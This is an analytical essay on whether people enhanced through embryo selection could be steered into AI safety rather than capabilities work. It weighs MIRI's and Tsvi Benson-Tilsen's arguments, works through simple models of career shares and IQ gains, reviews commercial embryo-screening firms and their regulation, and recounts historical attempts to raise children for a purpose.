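# Who could steer biologically enhanced people toward AI safety work

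## Why the careers of enhanced people matter to plans for AI safety

Human intelligence amplification is any method of making living or future people substantially more intelligent. Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) see amplification as one of the few ways to avoid the danger. They expect companies to build superintelligence, AI that far outdoes humans at every mental task. They also think nobody is close to solving alignment, the technical problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. More intelligent researchers might be able to solve it if today's cannot.

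The best-known version of the plan comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the plan they describe on the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, governments first shut down frontier AI development. Then a large number of researchers, enhanced to a step or two above the level of Einstein or John von Neumann, spend years or decades on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge from the feeling of having it. People can usually try again after that kind of mistake, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. They hope that much more intelligent people would catch their own rationalizations before making such an attempt. They consider it very uncertain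 whether the plan would work and want other options explored too. On a companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they appeal for biotechnologists, funders and policymakers, and suggest that smarter people might also lower the risk by designing better treaties and professional rules.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reached a similar view from inside the field. According to a profile in Mother Jones (2026), the mathematician spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem of AI safety. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make choices about the genomes of their future children. One form, embryo selection, is already on sale. A couple has several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) tested, and one is chosen for implantation partly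 for its genes. One 2019 estimate put the gain from choosing among five embryos at 2.5 IQ points on average. Benson-Tilsen has much larger gains in mind, on the order of 30 or 50 points.

Whether biological enhancement makes the world safer depends on what work the enhanced people do. Safety work is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including work on alignment. Capabilities work is the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. Both require mathematics, programming and an intuitive sense of how learning systems behave, and the large AI companies hire for both. Greater intelligence would make a person better at either kind of work, but it would not determine which one they choose.

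### The case that amplification helps, and the case that it hurts

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk, he begins with the reversal test, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and that the present level of human intelligence is unlikely to be the safest possible one by luck. He concludes that raising it would probably reduce the danger, though he grants that such a short argument is not proof.

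People who want artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with human-level ability or better across the board) usually justify it by the benefits it would bring, such as cures for cancer and cheap energy. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of human geniuses were already supplying these, there would be less reason to risk building AGI. He adds that a richer society could spare more attention to watch AI developers and might treat its brightest children better. He suspects that unhappy childhoods push some of them into capabilities work, but says he does not know whether the share is 4 percent or 40.

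The main argument in Benson-Tilsen's essay is that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, an AI that wreaks havoc is easier to build than one that does good. Developers can also fail to build AGI many times and learn from each failure, but they have to make the first AGI safe on the first attempt. More brainpower should therefore help most with problems that people have to think through in advance. To the objection that many of the new geniuses would join the AI companies, Benson-Tilsen answers that society already sends clever people there, and that this is a separate hard problem that will also take brainpower to fix. That may be so, but the added brainpower helps only if enhanced people start working on that problem before AI companies recruit them.

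His *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects every reason he could find for thinking that amplification would make things worse. He warns that he does not believe many of them as stated, though some concern him. A prominent one is that money and status could draw enhanced people into capabilities work. Researchers have kept entering the field despite years of public warnings, so children who grow up with both the warnings and the salaries may well do the same, and AI companies may try especially hard to recruit enhanced people.

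Alignment may also make poorer use of the talent it does get. Capabilities researchers have many experiments to run, get results quickly, and can easily combine one person's training method with another's architecture. Benson-Tilsen says that the important problems in alignment mostly appear only in systems that do not exist yet, and that newcomers must first learn why whole families of ideas fail. The work depends on patience, humility and judgement, which are only loosely related to IQ. He concludes that capabilities research gains from having more somewhat smart people, while alignment gains mostly from extremely smart ones, which is awkward for embryo selection as companies now sell it.

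Even an equal boost to both fields might not help. If alignment needs thirty more years and AGI fifteen, AGI will still arrive first when both fields move twice as fast. In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen also answers his own reversal test. The present level of intelligence may be special because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and they might not keep up with a sudden change.

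One reader estimated in the comments that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were doing anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago, one could say they had never thought about it. The reader argued that the better explanation now is that strategic good sense has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen questioned the estimate because it applied rich-country test scores to the whole world, and the reader lowered it to six or seven million. He responded tentatively to the main argument, saying he expected to still think amplification very valuable, but that the point makes good parenting and a healthy intellectual climate for enhanced children more valuable. This concedes a good deal, because it makes the result depend on influences that no embryo test supplies. The reader's evidence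 is an impression, not a survey, but a defender of the plan still needs some reason to expect enhanced people to choose differently from the very intelligent people already alive.

### Who decides, from embryo to career

In 2026, a couple in the United States with five viable embryos can have a company send them a polygenic score for each one, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and then choose among the embryos. Kian Sadeghi, founder of the screening company Nucleus, told Mother Jones that only prospective parents can make these choices. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another screening company, said that clients look at serious health risks first, and that some care a lot about IQ and some not at all. After the company delivers its report, it has no further claim on anyone. The industry's investors, including Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen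 and OpenAI's Sam Altman, influence which techniques get developed, and they are also heavily invested in AI.

Suppose an enhanced girl is born in 2027. For eighteen years, her parents and teachers choose her schools and much of what she hears about the world, including about AI. In 2045 she picks a subject, and a university decides whether to admit her. By the time she graduates in 2049, philanthropists and governments have settled how many safety jobs exist, and AI companies have settled what they will pay. She accepts one of the offers employers make her, perhaps without ever having heard that anyone hoped she would work on AI safety.

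This story has no allocator, meaning a person or body with the power to decide who works on what. Each party controls one step and loses that control at the next. The people who most want the enhanced person to do safety work control none of the steps, unless they are her parents or are offering her a job.

In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, Benson-Tilsen traces the abuses of the eugenics movement to the belief that some traits are simply good and that society should ensure children have them. He would instead leave the choice to parents, with each couple deciding independently, and he distrusts the state. He also assumes open access to the technology, and he considers restricting it to morally good people mostly infeasible and ethically fraught.

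When Benson-Tilsen proposed the field to effective altruists in *New cause area* (2026), a critic objected that the children might not use their talents against existential risk, or for any greater good. He replied that they "can and should do what they want", and asked whether the critic thought the result would be bad on balance. In the same discussion he described a "motivational firewall" between his private reason for the work, AI risk, and what he asks of society, which is to let parents have healthy and capable children on their own terms. He fears that without this separation, someone could use a supposed benefit to humanity to justify pressure on people's reproductive choices. That leaves the hope that if enough parents use the technology, some of the children will have both the intellect and the other qualities that the problem demands.

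### How many would have to choose safety work

In a rough model, enhanced people who go into AI do more good than harm on average only if enough of them choose safety work over capabilities work. If each one who enters safety work does an amount of good *b*, each one who enters capabilities work does an amount of harm *h*, and a share *p* chooses safety, the average effect per person is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*).

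If a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, more than half of the enhanced people who enter either field must choose safety for the good to outweigh the harm. The break-even share is a fifth if the harm is a quarter of the good, and three quarters if the harm is three times the good.

Suppose there are 50 enhanced AI researchers, 15 of them in safety work, and steering (any deliberate attempt to change which career a person chooses) moves five of the 50, or ten percentage points, from capabilities to safety. All the figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured *b* or *h*.

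| Assumed harm | Break-even share | Net effect with 15 of 50 in safety | Net effect with 20 of 50 in safety | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = *b*/4 | 20% | +6.25*b* | +12.5*b* | +6.25*b* |
| *h* = *b* | 50% | −20*b* | −10*b* | +10*b* |
| *h* = 3*b* | 75% | −90*b* | −70*b* | +20*b* |

Each person who moves from capabilities work to safety work adds *b* and removes *h*, so moving five people gains 5(*b* + *h*) wherever the group started. Steering therefore gains the most when capabilities work is most harmful, but that is also when moving five people falls furthest short of keeping the group from doing net harm, which would take 23. Persuading five people to leave capabilities work for medicine gains 5*h*, which is three quarters of the benefit of moving them to safety work when *h* is three times *b*.

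The formula assumes that every entrant is average and that every job would otherwise go unfilled. But an AI company that loses one candidate hires the next, which lowers *h*, and *b* is also lower wherever good applicants outnumber safety posts. If Benson-Tilsen is right that alignment gains little from moderately smart people, then *b* is small for anyone whose parents bought a few expected IQ points, and the break-even share rises. The formula also leaves out what enhanced people outside AI might do, which is where his argument from abundance would have its effect.

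Some people who plan for AI doubt that enough enhanced people would choose safety work. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. A commenter asked why enhancement played no part in the scenario's longer pause. One of its authors replied by asking what would happen if the "superbabies" simply raced to superintelligence and got there sooner because they were smarter, and pointed out that plenty of people with very high IQs already work at Anthropic and OpenAI. The commenter answered that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the racers. Neither had data on how career choice in AI varies with intelligence. The people now at the AI companies are an imperfect guide to children who will grow up hearing warnings about AI, because they themselves grew up before most of those warnings.

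A halt of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares want would change this calculation, because it would eliminate most, but not all, capabilities jobs before the enhanced children started looking for work. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which involves giant training runs and visible data centers, from "Blue" research, which is speculative and can be done by a few people with ordinary computers. Regulators can find Red research far more easily. Blue research is limited mainly by a shortage of difficult ideas, so he expects very intelligent people to be drawn to it and to speed it up the most.

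### Whether they would arrive in time

The girl from the 2026 embryo turns 22 in 2049, and a doctorate would add several years. Benson-Tilsen puts the delay at 15 to 20 years, noting that von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20. But choosing an embryo in 2026 provides very little enhancement. Benson-Tilsen has guessed that spending $200 million to $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible in five or ten years. If so, the first strongly enhanced people would turn 22 between about 2054 and 2059.

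Superintelligence could arrive before the girl grows up. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it arrives in 2030, when she would be three, unless governments act. The group's recommended plan delays it only until 2040, when she would be thirteen. In Axios' *First look* (2026), one of the plan's advocates says the careful version would take "maybe a decade or so". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

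AI may also take over the research that she would have done. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies already credit AI with writing a substantial fraction of their code. Many researchers who doubt that they can solve alignment themselves are drawn to the idea of handing it to AI as well. Yudkowsky and Soares understand the appeal but reject the idea, arguing that people cannot check whether an AI's solution to the deep problem is safe, and that an AI able to find one would already be dangerous. Even if they are right about AI in 2026, the girl's usefulness will depend on what AI still cannot do in 2049.

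In a 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen concedes most of the timing objection, writing that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. One reply is to halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan cannot run alongside AI development, and Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for a halt that could hold for decades, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Benson-Tilsen adds that unless something is accomplished during a pause, the world will face the same problem when it ends. A writer from the AI Futures Project suggested other uses for the time, such as better public reasoning and reliable lie detectors, and did not rate enhancement above them.

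Another reply is that the forecasts may be wrong. Benson-Tilsen thinks that current systems got most of their abilities by absorbing what humans had already worked out, and that nobody has shown they can do original thinking at a human level. He puts the chance of AGI within 15 years at 80 percent at most. A commenter replied that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, already produces skills that the people who set the tasks did not have. The commenter also said the newest models can produce strong technical results.

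His last reply is a calculation that assumes AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and that enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years at the present pace or in 40 with more effort now. The gain from the effort is the chance that AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50, which is 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percentage points. With a 10 percent chance each year, the gain is still about 1 point, which is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the girl reaches 2049 before AGI arrives is about 31 percent at 5 percent a year, and about 9 percent at 10 percent a year.

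The calculation assumes that the enhanced generation succeeds. If that generation had a one-in-five chance of making the world safe, the 5 points would shrink to 1. The calculation also spreads the risk evenly over the years, which always leaves some chance that the danger arrives late. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates expects most of the danger before 2040, so for them, speeding up reprogenetics would gain almost nothing without a halt.

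## What parents and screening companies decide before birth

The first people who could influence an enhanced child's career are the parents who choose the embryo. They might choose one likely to become a more intelligent adult or, in principle, one likely to care about preventing disasters. Several companies sell predictions of intelligence, but none sells a prediction of who will want to do safety work, and a lack of customers is far from the only obstacle to making one.

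### How a couple buys an embryo score

A couple starts with IVF. The woman takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once, a doctor collects the eggs, and a laboratory fertilizes them. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical cycle produces three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. After five or six days, an embryologist takes a few cells from each embryo and freezes the embryos while a laboratory reads the cells' DNA.

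The screening company uses that DNA to calculate polygenic scores. For each genetic variant, its software multiplies the number of copies the embryo carries by a weight, which is the strength of the variant's association with the trait in adults. The score is the sum of these results. For intelligence, the weights come from studies that compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of adults with their performance on cognitive tests. The company Nucleus checks more than 7 million places in each embryo's DNA, according to Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*.

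The couple receives a report on every embryo and tells the clinic which one to transfer to the womb. If that embryo fails to implant, or the pregnancy ends in miscarriage, they move to their next choice.

The company's role ends when it delivers its report on the embryos. According to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), Nucleus gives couples software to upload and sort their embryos' genetic data, and its founder stresses that couples should have full control over that data.

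Screening companies have some influence over which embryo a couple picks, because they decide which traits to predict and how to combine the predictions. Many offer an "embryo health score", which averages the predicted risks of different diseases, giving more weight to worse diseases. A couple who take the top-ranked embryo accept the company's view of what matters. A company that wanted more safety researchers could add a score for a suitable trait, if anyone knew how to make one, but it could not force parents to use it.

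### What companies sell, and where it is legal

Live Science (2026) named four companies that sell polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. They differ in how openly they sell predictions of intelligence.

Nucleus is the most open about it. It launched its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999, and NDTV's *Controversy erupts as US startup offers opportunity to genetically optimise future babies* later gave a price of $8,999 for up to 20 embryos. In November 2026, Komando put the price at about $6,000, plus the cost of IVF. The service screens for roughly 2,000 hereditary diseases, as well as height, eye color and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* in December 2026.

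Herasight also predicts IQ, and costs more. The title of a 2026 episode of Kim Komando's show, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*, refers to the price of Herasight's scoring. Orchid has concentrated on disease. It looks for genetic causes of intellectual disability but, at least as of 2025, did not market an IQ score. That year it charged $2,500 per embryo, or $12,500 for a couple with five embryos.

For most buyers, IVF costs more than the polygenic scores. *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, a LessWrong guide for parents, put the total cost at $30,000 to $100,000, depending on the mother's age and how large a benefit the couple want.

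No federal law in the United States limits the traits parents may screen for. States regulate laboratories, which can limit where a company offers its services. Nucleus, for example, could not offer its services in New York when it covered the subway there with advertisements in late 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025).

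Most other resistance in the United States comes from bodies that cannot forbid anything. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the watchdog found the company's evidence did not show it could accurately pick out the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, holds that clinics should not offer polygenic screening yet and that choosing embryos for intelligence or height is outside reproductive medicine.

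Britain is much stricter. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in the law, chiefly to avoid serious medical conditions, and selecting for intelligence is not one of them. But the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples were asking their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States. A British clinic is still not allowed to choose an embryo based on its predicted IQ, although it is hard to see how it could stop a couple from doing so if they don't disclose their reasons.

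A government can thus try to stop companies from offering a score, but neither country's law lets anyone require parents to select for a trait.

### How many IQ points the choice is worth

The size of the benefit depends on how many embryos a couple has and how well the score predicts IQ. Compared with an embryo picked at random, the expected gain from picking the one with the highest score is

gain = *i*(*n*) × *r* × 15 / √2

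Here *n* is the number of embryos, *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ in the general population, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread. The term *i*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.16 for five draws and about 1.54 for ten.

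The formula divides by √2 because the embryos are siblings. Genetic variance among siblings is only about half that of the whole population, so the standard deviation of scores among a couple's embryos is smaller by a factor of about √2.

Researchers usually report *r*², the share of the differences between people that a score accounts for. If *r*² is 0.05, *r* is about 0.22, and the gain from choosing among five embryos is 1.16 × 0.22 × 15 / √2, or about 2.8 IQ points.

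Karavani and colleagues got almost the same answer with a different method. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of young Greek men, paired at random as if they were couples, and predicted each embryo's IQ with a genetic score that explained 4.3 percent of the variance. Choosing the best of five embryos gained about 2.5 points over the average embryo, and choosing the best of ten about 3. They predicted that a score explaining four times as much variance would only double the gain, to about 6 points with ten embryos, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained.

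Nucleus now reports a score of roughly that strength. In September 2026 it published a model that, by its own account, explained about 19 percent of the variation in cognitive ability within families. It tested the model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its headline figure was a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos, which Radar Digital explains is the expected gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. A couple choosing at random would not usually pick the lowest. Using the company's own method, the top scorer's expected advantage over an average embryo is half as large, about 7.2 points.

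The formula reproduces these numbers almost exactly:

| Share of variance explained (*r*²) | Embryos | Expected gain over a random embryo | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 5% | 10 | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 19% | 5 | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 19% | 10 | 7.1 points | 14.2 points |

So Nucleus's arithmetic is correct if its 19 percent figure is correct. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that scores tend to predict less well within families than among unrelated people, because they partly reflect ancestry or the home that parents provide, both of which siblings share. A test on siblings is therefore the right test, but one outside analysis that Komando cites still put the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. Nobody has measured the IQ of children whose parents chose them this way.

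Several practical problems reduce the gain further. Ten embryos is twice the typical number, and the count falls as the mother gets older. Scores work considerably less well for people without European ancestry. Some embryos never lead to a birth, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, modeled these losses in two groups of IVF patients and estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. However, it used cost figures from 2016, when scores for intelligence were much weaker.

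The gain is also an average, and individual children vary widely around it. Karavani and colleagues modeled an optimistic case in which average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15 percent of the variance in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 percent prediction interval runs from 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is still about one in four. They also tested real people, using height, which scores predict much better than IQ. In 28 large families with adult children, the child with the top score was the tallest only about a quarter of the time.

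For plans that depend on exceptional researchers, the number of people at the top of the range matters more than the average. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. Raising the average by 7 points, with the spread unchanged, would make it about one in 170. That would be a significant change if millions of parents did it, but more than 99 percent of the children would still not reach that level. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen hopes for gains of 30 to 50 points, which choosing among five or ten embryos cannot produce, even at the highest accuracy expected of present methods.

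### What parents want from the scores

People are more willing to act on information about an embryo's likely intelligence than to ask for it. This is the main finding of a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Edmond Awad, Julian Savulescu and colleagues, summarized in the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*. The researchers recruited 1,467 American adults, with quotas to match the national population, and divided them into two groups.

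Researchers asked 735 participants in one study whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes. Seventy-nine percent would test for heart disease, 65 percent for low IQ, 58 percent for antisocial behavior and 55 percent for vision impairment. The other 732 participants saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose between them. They chose embryos with a raised risk of heart disease 40 percentage points less often than embryos with an average risk. The gap was 36 points for antisocial behavior, 32 for low IQ and 19 for vision impairment. A parallel study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern with slightly larger gaps.

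The journal accepted the design and analysis plan before the researchers collected any data, so they had less room to pick the results they liked. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants saw every attribute in the same format, as if science could predict antisocial behavior as well as it predicts heart disease. The researchers also asked about avoiding low IQ, and parents who want that may not be trying to have an exceptionally intelligent child. Earlier studies that asked about seeking high IQ found less enthusiasm, and the researchers think the wording may explain much of the difference.

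In a nationally representative experiment with 6,823 Americans in January 2022, about 38 percent said they would be more likely than not to use polygenic screening to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college, compared with 68 percent for a course preparing the child for the SAT, the college admissions test.

IVF patients and providers have mixed feelings about embryo screening. In interviews with 26 patients and 27 fertility specialists, *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening* found that both groups were more likely to see screening for traits as eugenic than screening for diseases. But in a study described in Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic embryo screening*, patients and clinicians thought it natural for parents to prefer embryos with the best chances of health or desirable traits.

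There is little evidence about what actual buyers want, and it mostly suggests that they prioritize health. Jonathan Anomaly has a product to sell when he says that Herasight's clients look at serious disease first, but a customer's account is consistent with his remark. *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, a LessWrong post by Metacelsus (2026), is about the five embryos that he and his wife were comparing. He wanted to improve on the standard health score by allowing for medical progress. For example, a boy born in 2027 with a high risk of heart disease probably won't have any trouble until about 2072, when treatment may be much better. Metacelsus was thinking carefully about the distant future, on a forum where many people worry about AI, but he was trying to predict how ill his child would be.

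None of these studies examined whether parents would want a child inclined toward a particular cause. The closest result is for antisocial behavior, which shows that people will choose an embryo partly for its predicted character when shown the prediction. But they want to avoid a child who harms others, which is very different from wanting one who becomes an alignment researcher.

### Could parents select for the wish to do safety work?

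Geneticists build a score for a trait by comparing the DNA of many people who have more or less of it. In an online discussion of embryo selection as a route to alignment, one participant imagined building such a score by comparing people who work to reduce existential risk with people whose work increases it. The participant knew of no such research, so nobody can say how much genes influence that choice. Useful scores for most traits have required samples of half a million people or more, and far fewer than that have ever worked on AI safety.

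AI safety is a young field, and many of its researchers found it through particular universities, websites and groups of friends. Even with a bigger sample, a genetic study would partly reflect who happened to encounter these. Any real differences in temperament it found would be those of people who joined a small and unfashionable field before 2026. By the time a child born in 2027 looks for work, safety research might be a well-paid profession that attracts quite different people, or it might barely exist.

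An alternative is to select for personality, which geneticists have studied a great deal. The participant suggested conscientiousness or concern for others as a proxy, but noted that nobody had tested whether either predicts work on existential risk. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko estimated that genetic differences account for about 40 percent of the variation in personality between people. The estimate was 47 percent in twin studies and 22 percent in family and adoption studies.

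Present scores capture only a small part of this. In a 2025 genetic study of 611,000 to 1.14 million people, depending on the trait, Ted Schwaba and colleagues found that common variants account for about 5 to 9 percent of the differences in each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness. A score made from those variants cannot explain more than that, and in practice explains less.

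A rough calculation shows that parents could achieve little with such a score. Suppose that 30 percent of enhanced AI researchers would choose safety work anyway, and that a person's leaning toward it follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.3 with some personality trait. Nobody has measured that correlation, and 0.3 is probably generous. If parents choose the best of five embryos with a score that explains 2 percent of the trait, the expected share in safety work rises to about 31 percent. With ten embryos and a score that explains 9 percent, it rises to between 33 and 34 percent. In a group of 50 researchers, that is fewer than two extra people in safety work, even if every couple had ten embryos and selected for nothing else.

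Selecting for personality also reduces the gain in intelligence. If parents give equal weight to two unrelated scores, the gain on each falls by a factor of √2. With ten embryos, Nucleus's 7.2 IQ points would become about 5.1. Parents who also select against cancer or schizophrenia would gain even fewer IQ points.

It is also unclear which personality trait would help. AI companies value conscientious people as much as safety institutes do. Someone who cares deeply about others might work on alignment, or might build more powerful AI in the hope of curing diseases. Selecting for kindness could be a good idea for other reasons, if it is permissible at all, but it might not make a child more likely to choose safety research over capabilities research. That choice depends heavily on a person's beliefs about AI, which form after birth.

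Even a good score would matter only if parents wanted to use it. The same participant pointed out that parents would have to be convinced of the danger from AI before they would select for a child who wants to reduce it, which makes the idea somewhat circular. Most couples have no reason to give up a lower risk of heart disease or a few expected IQ points for a slightly higher chance that their child enters a particular profession.

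Another participant replied that people who worry about AI could be among the first to use embryo selection for intelligence, so their children would make up an unusually large share of the first enhanced generation. This would matter most if AGI arrives in the second half of the century, when few enhanced people except the children of early adopters would have had time to grow up. There is some evidence for the reply, since LessWrong has hosted a detailed guide to buying polygenic screening, and Metacelsus, who writes there, has bought it. But two posts are weak evidence of how many such parents there are, and early adopters may equally include people who build AI for a living.

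The second participant also predicted that if scientists took the genomes of people who care a lot about existential risk and replaced their rare, mostly harmful variants with common ones, the resulting people might be far more intelligent and still predisposed to care. This would require making whole human genomes to order, which nobody can do, and it assumes that the predisposition is genetic.

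If early adoption does help, it will be mostly because of who the parents are. All of a couple's embryos inherit from the same two people, so any genetic tendency toward caution in the parents will reach the child to some degree whichever embryo they pick. The parents will also raise the child. The participant who called the idea circular concluded that genetics could not replace persuading people that misaligned AI is a serious threat, and parents who already believe this would have about eighteen years to persuade their child.

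## What families have achieved by raising children for a purpose

Parents can influence a child's career mainly by teaching a subject early, choosing the people the child grows up among, bringing the child into a cause the family shares, and giving or withholding approval. Parents in the most famous attempts to raise a child for a purpose usually combined several of these methods. They were good at developing their children's skills but much less reliable at getting them to use those skills as adults in the way the parents had hoped.

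### John Stuart Mill

James Mill, a Scottish writer living in London, led a group of reformers known as the Philosophic Radicals. He and his ally Jeremy Bentham worked for religious toleration and legal reform, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*. They were utilitarians, who believed that people should judge actions and laws by how much happiness they produce. James Mill set out to raise his eldest son, John Stuart, born in 1806, to carry on the work.

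John Stuart Mill says in his *Autobiography* that he was told he began Greek at three. He started Latin at seven and had reached differential calculus by about twelve. His father, James, wrote a history of India at the table where John studied Greek, and let John interrupt him for every word he did not know. On walks before breakfast, John described what he had read the day before. James explained his ideas about government and morality, and John had to restate them in his own words. When John took England's side in the American War of Independence, his father corrected him.

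Mill's education went beyond drill. Nicholas Capaldi's biography *John Stuart Mill* quotes Mill's recollection that his father, James, never told him anything he could work out by thinking until he had tried as hard as he could. But James was harsh and showed little affection, and Mill described his education as one of fear rather than love.

At fifteen, Mill read Bentham and acquired what he called "an object in life; to be a reformer of the world". This kept him happy for about five years. Then, in the autumn of 1826, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened at that instant. He realized he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted through the winter.

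Mill found the explanation in his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the general good, but they had also trained him to analyze every idea. He came to think that this habit wears away feelings that rest only on association. He still had the skills his father had taught him, but no desire for the ends they were meant to serve. If he was right, a more intelligent child may sooner lose an attachment to a cause that the parents created.

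He recovered, partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry. He still held that happiness was the test of conduct, but now thought people found it by aiming at something else. He also came to believe that education should cultivate feelings as well as reasoning, and that his father's theory of government rested on too few truths. In later life he argued for individual liberty and for women's right to vote. James Mill had succeeded in raising a reformer, though John had revised his father's doctrines. John also followed his father into the East India Company, joining at seventeen and staying for 35 years.

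### William Sidis and the Polgár sisters

The Boston psychologist Boris Sidis wanted a gifted son and raised William, born in 1898, according to his own theories. William lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at eleven and graduated from Harvard at sixteen. He taught mathematics in Texas for less than a year, then went to law school but left without a degree. After police arrested him at a socialist parade in 1919, his parents kept him in their sanatorium for a year and threatened him with an asylum. He broke with them and supported himself with routine clerical work.

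When the New Yorker tracked Sidis down in 1937, he sued the magazine for invading his privacy, and lost. According to the article, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit summarized it in *Sidis v. FR Pub. Corporation* (1940), he had a breakdown, came to feel revulsion for his former life of fame and study, and chose work that would not need his mathematical talent. He still wrote books on cosmology and American history, but he avoided the career everyone expected. Nobody can tell how much of his withdrawal was due to the early lessons, because newspapers had also followed him since childhood, fellow students had threatened him, and his parents had confined him as an adult.

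László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, believed that parents could turn almost any healthy child into a genius by starting early and specializing. He and his wife Klára taught their three daughters at home in Budapest. They settled on chess, which has objective results and had interested the eldest, Susan, when she was about four. Susan became women's world champion. Judit, the youngest, became a grandmaster at fifteen, younger than Bobby Fischer had been, and later ranked eighth in the world among men and women. Sofia became an international master but moved away from competition and towards art.

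The Polgárs' is probably the most successful planned upbringing on record, and chess suited it unusually well. A chess player who makes a mistake usually finds out within hours, and a rating tracks her progress from year to year. A young alignment researcher gets no comparable feedback. The Polgárs also did not need their daughters to hold any particular belief about the world, because enjoying the game and wanting to win were enough.

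The sisters got both their genes and their lessons from their parents, so their success doesn't show how much the lessons alone contributed. Raising adopted children in the same way would have been a better test. Carlin Flora reported in Psychology Today in 2005 that a Dutch billionaire had offered to help László adopt three boys and do this, but Klára talked László out of it.

### The children of the Nobel sperm bank

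Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from plastic eyeglass lenses, believed that humanity was in genetic decline. In 1980 he opened the Repository for Germinal Choice, a California sperm bank meant to produce scientists and leaders. The journalist David Plotz, who later traced some of the families, explained in WFAE's *Telling the Full Story of 'The Genius Factory'* (2005) that three Nobel laureates donated at first but withdrew after hostile publicity, and that none of their sperm produced a child. Graham turned to professors and businessmen instead. The bank produced a little over 200 children before it closed in 1999.

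Of these cases, Graham's plan most closely resembles the hopes some people now have for enhanced children. He tried to create gifted people and expected the world to benefit, but other people raised them. He did not fully control the genes either. Salon's *Who's your daddy?* (2005), a review of Plotz's book, reports that one popular donor had lied about his IQ to get in.

In May 2001, Plotz described 15 of the children, aged 6 to 19 and from nine families, for Slate. Half a dozen parents reported perfect grade averages, and five said their child had tested at the top of the school. But the families had volunteered, Plotz had communicated directly with only three of the children, and he had no test scores. By 2005 he had been in touch with about 30. He found that they were above-average students, though they varied widely. He gave much of the credit to their mothers, because he thought women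 determined enough to seek out a "genius" sperm bank would have had accomplished children with any donor.

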